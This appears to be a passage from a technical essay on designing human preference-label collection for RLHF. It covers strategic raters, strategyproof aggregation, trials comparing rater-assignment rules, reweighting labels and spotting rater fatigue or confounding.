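*Carrot and Stick* includes another payment rule that allows for groups with different views. It rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with anyone else. A preference collector could replace friends with raters from the same population group. But when the groups agree on a comparison, the bonus and the penalty cancel out on average, so careful work on it earns nothing extra.

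Payment by agreement could therefore work for checking facts or predicting what most people would find offensive. It is a poor choice for a panel that represents the public, because it pays members with unusual views to hide them.

### Raters who want to steer the model

In the models discussed so far, raters want to earn money and save effort. Some raters may also care what the AI model learns, which is more likely when they compare answers about abortion or gun control than when they label photographs of dogs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideologically motivated raters alongside inattentive ones. Attention checks will not catch ideologically motivated raters who read every word.

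In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) consider raters who report how likely it is that people will prefer one response. A rater who believes the chance is 70% may report 100% to raise the average more. To counter this, Hao and Duan propose comparing the reports with customers' actual preferences after every round and multiplying each rater's weight by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α controls how fast weights change.

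If the rater is right about the 70%, an honest report has an expected squared error of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30. At α = 0.1, the honest rater's weight after 50 rounds is about 1.6 times the exaggerator's. Hao and Duan prove that honest reports maximise a rater's total weight over time. They also prove that simple averaging and taking the median can both perform worse than the best single rater indefinitely.

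The proof covers only raters who want as much weight as possible, whatever they use it for. A rater who cares about one political issue might instead accept less weight later to change the model's answers now. The method also treats customers' preferences as the truth, so raters with minority views lose influence even when they are honest. Hao and Duan's simulation used randomly generated preferences, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not how real raters would react.

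*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters care about the final model, which is closer to the worry about politics. It shows that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing method. In its example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about, which gives them a lot of influence over the outcome.

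A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result for themselves by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the average benefit that the best model would provide, or 5% with 20 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can be very bad for everyone else.

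This is a worst case, and further assumptions allow a compromise. The team estimates a separate reward function for each rater and takes the median of each weight across raters. Suppose five raters' true weights on caution are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last rater acts as if their weight were 50, the average jumps from 3 to 12 but the median stays at 3. The full method also allows for uncertainty in each estimate. This leaves raters a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as they provide more labels.

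The method is hard to combine with assignment by quality. Its protection depends on each rater's comparisons covering the full range of things the model might do, and matching raters to topics narrows that range. The method also needs enough labels from each rater to estimate their reward function, far more than MultiPref's raters gave.

Another approach is to use financial incentives. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that suitable charges can make honesty each rater's best strategy, and suggests that large AI companies could apply them as negative payments. Contractors seem unlikely to accept a job in which their opinions could cost them money. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think payments are often impractical.

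Assignment offers some simpler protection against steering. A rater with a cause can look for comparisons about it under pull, but under push they have to rate what they are assigned, unless they can skip everything else. A collector should therefore watch for raters whose skips leave them with mostly one contested topic. Limiting each person's share of a topic helps for the same reason. Steering is also harder for raters who, like Katya, don't know whose model they are training. But a company that wants raters to decide a question on the public's behalf has to tell them what they are deciding, and then accept that some will vote strategically.

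## Testing an assignment rule and spotting its failures

A team can test whether assignment by quality is worth the money by comparing it with simpler rules. Gold questions and bonuses use money that could have bought more labels, so even a sensible rule may produce a worse reward model than random assignment.

### A trial with three arms

The team randomly splits raters who have all passed the same entry test into three groups of, say, 50. Raters in the first group choose comparisons from a list. The system assigns comparisons at random in the second group and by estimated quality in the third. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a working rule of the third kind, which assigns prompts to 29 professional raters based on their expertise and past performance.

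Each group draws at random from the same collection of comparisons, so no group starts with easier material. The groups should have equal budgets, even though this will give them different numbers of labels. At about $1.30 per label, the price Banerjee and colleagues reported, $13,000 buys 10,000 labels. If the 50 raters in the third group each answer 20 extra gold questions at that price, the remaining money covers only 9,000 real comparisons.

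Raters may not choose some comparisons in the first group. The team should leave these unlabelled, because such gaps are one effect of letting people choose. It should also shuffle the list separately for each rater. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled Icelandic blog comments for sentiment, emotion and other qualities, and the types of question that came later in the sequence received fewer answers.

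The team then trains a reward model on each arm's labels, using the same base model and settings, and measures how often each reward model predicts the choices of a separate test panel.

### Who should label the test comparisons

Testing each reward model on labels held back from its own raters would be circular, even if it saved the team money, because the raters' shared tastes would appear in both the training data and the test. Suppose the choice depends on length in 30% of test comparisons. The selected raters prefer the longer response in 80% of these, and the public in 40%. If a reward model has learned to pick the longer response in these comparisons and is right on 75% of the rest, it will score 76.5% against the selected raters' labels and 64.5% against the public's.

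OpenAI measured a milder version of this effect in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. All these raters had passed the same screening, so the drop could be larger for an outside panel. A drop of 2.8 points is already larger than many of the differences a trial would be designed to detect.

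*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found much larger drops in accuracy when workers had written the material themselves. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by writers who were not in the training set than on a random sample. In two other datasets, accuracy fell in about half of the tests. The effect is probably weaker when raters only choose between responses, but Anthropic's raters also wrote the prompts. Geva and colleagues recommend that no one contribute to both the training and test sets.

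The panel should fit the purpose the team chose at the start, so it could consist of the designers, experts or a random sample of the population.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which used human judgements to compare two metrics, has safeguards worth copying. A separate team recruited and managed the 46 contractors behind an information barrier, so the researchers had no contact with them. That team could exclude a contractor only for reasons unrelated to either metric. It excluded one, and the researchers reported that restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. One permitted reason for exclusion was low agreement with others. A panel representing the public should not use that reason, because it would exclude people with minority views.

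### How many comparisons and training runs

Suppose one arm's reward model is right 70% of the time and another's 72%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each arm needs about this many test comparisons if the test sets are independent:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.02² ≈ 8,000

Testing all the reward models on the same comparisons takes far fewer comparisons than testing each on its own set. Any two models will both be right or both be wrong on most comparisons, and only the rest help to tell them apart. If exactly one of the two is right on 15% of comparisons, the test needs about 2,900 comparisons, and at 25% it needs about 4,900. A trial with three arms has three pairs to compare, and a standard correction for this adds about a third, which raises the 2,900 to about 3,900. At 20 comparisons each, that requires about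 195 panel members.

If panel members agree with one another about as often as OpenAI's raters did, even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of their labels. A two-point difference is therefore a larger share of the possible improvement than it would be if the model could reach 100%.

Accuracy varies by chance between training runs, even when the test set is large. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs per arm reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points.

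Repeating the training on the same labels doesn't capture the variation due to which raters were randomly assigned to each arm. To include it, the team can sample each arm's raters with replacement before each run and train on those raters' labels. This requires more than five runs, but each can take little compute if the team trains only the last layer of the reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) repeated its experiment with 50 random seeds in this way.

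That paper also includes a test closer to how developers use reward models. For each of 1,000 new prompts, every reward model picked the best of the same eight responses, and two other reward models judged the picks. In a trial of assignment rules, the panel should do the judging, because an AI judge reflects the preferences of whoever labelled its training data.

### Active selection against random choice

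The random arm can do nearly as well as the assignment rule. On PRISM, choosing both raters and comparisons had beaten random selection by a point or less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of comparisons alone, on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selecting by the model's uncertainty barely improved win rate over random choice and made each round of training take about 20 times as long. The labels came from AI judges, so the result is not evidence about human disagreement. In some runs the trained model won over 90% of its contests while its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so a team that goes on to train a language model should also check the model's general abilities.

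*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) provides evidence from human labels. It compared five methods for learning rewards in 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or steering through a maze. Each method had an active version, which chose the question expected to reveal the most, and a version that chose questions at random. The limit was normally 60 questions per task, after an initial eight.

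Zhou and Biyik compared five active methods with their random versions. With simulated labels, generated by one reward function per task, three of the five active methods clearly beat their random versions. When they repeated the comparison with labels that an earlier project had collected from a crowd, none of the active versions beat random choice, and no method predicted the crowd's preferences well.

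Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd contained people with different preferences, which their methods were not built to handle. That is plausible but untested, and careless answers could have had the same effect. The crowd experiment also used five random seeds per task instead of 12, so it was less able to detect a small improvement. The methods selected questions, not raters, so the result does not rule out a benefit from choosing who answers. It does suggest that a team should not rely on simulations in which all raters have the same preferences.

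### Keeping a share of assignments random

If assignment by quality does better in the trial, the system should still assign some comparisons at random and record the probability of every assignment. The random comparisons keep the quality scores current. If 20% of 20,000 labels are random, each of 100 raters gets about 40 random comparisons. If other raters also judge those comparisons, 40 is roughly enough to identify someone who has started to guess on everything.

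The recorded probabilities also let the collector estimate what the whole pool would have preferred. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the average of its members' probabilities of choosing a response. The plain share of labels is an unbiased estimate of this if the collector draws raters at random. If the rule favours some raters, each label needs a weight:

weight = probability under random assignment / probability under the actual rule

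Suppose the system has 100 raters. For each comparison, it picks a rater uniformly at random, from all 100 with probability 0.2 and from the ten with the highest estimated quality with probability 0.8. Each of those ten has a 0.2/100 + 0.8/10 = 0.082 chance of getting the comparison, and each of the others has a 0.002 chance. Under random assignment, every rater's chance would be 0.01. Suppose also that the top ten choose the shorter response 80% of the time and the others 50%.

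| | Ten favourites | Ninety others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Labels for the shorter response | 656 | 90 | 746 |
| Weight per label | 0.122 | 5 | |
| Weighted labels | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Weighted labels for the shorter response | 80 | 450 | 530 |

The raw data suggest that 74.6% prefer the shorter response, but the weighted figure is 53%, which is the true average for the pool. To train a reward model for this population, the collector multiplies each label's effect on training by its weight.

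After the correction, a label from one of the 90 counts 41 times as much as a favourite's, so a few careless clicks can change the result. The 1,000 weighted labels are also only as precise as about 220 labels from randomly assigned raters. Raising the random share to 50% would increase that to 550. With no random share, the other 90 raters would have no labels to weight, so nothing could recover their views.

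If raters can refuse work, the chance of getting a label also depends on how likely each person is to accept, so the collector has to log refusals and account for them when reweighting. Reweighting is appropriate only if the target is the average view of the pool. If the comparisons are about medical doses, for example, reweighting would restore the influence of raters who know less about dosing.

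### Work concentrated on a few raters

The effective number of raters is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the work. If 10 of 100 raters split 80% of the work evenly and the other 90 split the rest evenly, the effective number is about 15. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so the effective number could not have been above 31, however many others took part.

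Labels can become concentrated among a few raters even without a quality rule. In *Hotter and Colder*, raters gave 114 labels each on average, but half of them gave fewer than 28. The team should therefore calculate the effective number of raters for all three arms, and for each topic within each arm.

A low number suggests a possible problem, which the team can test by retraining. They can replace the busiest rater's labels with the same number from other raters and check whether accuracy on the panel's labels changes. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up a broader version of this check for robot control, retraining their reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 and 100 people.

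Besides capping each rater's share, a collector can choose raters for their variety. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Hear the Whole Story* (2015), propose choosing the group of workers whose members are least alike on average. They cite a theorem that diverse groups can outperform groups of the best individuals at solving problems, where people contribute different methods. For preferences, the better reason for variety is that the labels are supposed to represent more than a few people's tastes.

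### Scores that confirm themselves

If the score measures agreement, and raters with high scores supply most of the labels, those raters come to define the consensus used to score everyone. Suppose all the raters are equally careful, but half always prefer the longer response and half always prefer the shorter one. By chance, the first group gives 60% of the labels in the first round. Its members then agree with a randomly chosen label 60% of the time, and the other raters agree 40% of the time. If the system multiplies each rater's share of work by their score and rescales the shares to total 100%, the first group's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over the next three rounds.

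Agreement between two randomly chosen labels would rise from 52% to 93% over the same period, although nobody had become more careful. A team that watched only agreement would think the system was working very well. One warning sign is that agreement rises while accuracy on the outside panel's labels stays the same or falls. Another is a gap between raters' scores on assigned work and on random work. If scores came only from random work, every rater in this example would score 50%, and the loop would never start.

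Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Minority Reports* why such a system is appealing and why it is dangerous to use for preferences. Their policy predicts when a worker will disagree with the eventual majority and cancels that assignment before the worker does it. On image-labelling records from a professional platform, it cut repeat labels by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the majority's answers. It could cancel nearly all the assignments of a worker with consistently low accuracy without formally banning them.

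Cancelling those labels is a good saving when the question is whether an image contains a pedestrian. With preferences, the cancelled labels would often have shown that raters disagree about a comparison, and a measure based on the majority's answers would not reflect their loss. Liao and colleagues could test the policy on past records because the platform had assigned tasks at random, which is another reason to keep assigning a share of tasks at random. They also regularly recalibrated the policy's predictions.

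### Fatigue, practice and shared conditions

Giving the best raters more work may make them better or worse at it, and it is hard to predict which. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed long-term crowd workers on three kinds of image task. Their accuracy fell by an average of 1.5%, which was not statistically significant, and they became faster. But workers who stay that long may be the ones who cope well with the work.

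There is more evidence of change over shorter periods. In Liao and colleagues' records, workers disagreed with the majority more often after long stretches of continuous activity. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 images in one session. One improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then got worse and partly recovered. This person passed eight of ten attention checks, so a single pass mark would have missed the change. The researchers picked such cases because they showed drift, so the cases do not show how common drift is.

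In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, and the trend was clear for two of them. Agreement fell most steeply in those same batches. A preference collector can use a similar check. If the system randomises which response appears on the left, a careful rater's runs of clicks on the same side should average two clicks, while those of someone who clicks on the left 80% of the time average about three. Gold questions placed at random points in a session can then show whether accuracy has also changed.

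Sending comparisons in random order also limits the bias caused by changes in a rater's standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences as annoying or not. One of them labelled 5.6% of the sentences from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they did on a different day. Because the sentences came in random order, a change in that person's standards would have affected every kind of sentence about equally. If a collector instead sends out all the medical comparisons in the morning and all the legal ones late in the day, the effects of tiredness will look like a difference between medicine and law.

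The data can change as raters gain experience, even when their accuracy holds up. Anthropic's team discouraged repetition, and noted that experienced raters may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. The team also thought its raters had probably improved during the project, which made it harder to tell how much a new training method had helped. The three arms of a trial should therefore run at the same time, so that changes in the raters aren't mistaken for differences between the arms.

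Checks that compare raters with one another can miss a change that affects everyone. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress or distressing material could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, but they have not measured this effect. They add that the records needed to study it, such as what each rater saw earlier and how the system assigned the work, are often missing. Even a small shared effect would matter. If raters' errors had a correlation of 0.05, averaging 100 raters with equal workloads would reduce error only about as much as averaging 17 independent ones.

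### Topics tied to groups of raters

Matching raters to topics can confound the topic with the people who judge it. Letting raters choose their topics can do the same, since people pick subjects they like. In their experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measure the strength of this confounding by how often a user's type of prompt matches that user's own objective. A collector can use the assignment records to calculate something similar, the share of each topic's labels that comes from each group. If clinicians gave 30% of all labels but nearly all the medical ones, that would be a clear warning of confounding.

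Assigning some comparisons at random provides the missing overlap. Suppose a project has 2,000 labels on medical comparisons and assigns 20% of them at random from a pool in which 30% of raters are clinicians. About 280 labels will come from non-clinicians, which is enough to detect a gap of more than about six points in how often the two groups choose the longer response. If the gap is that large, the collector can ask clinicians only which response is medically correct and let a broader group judge the length.
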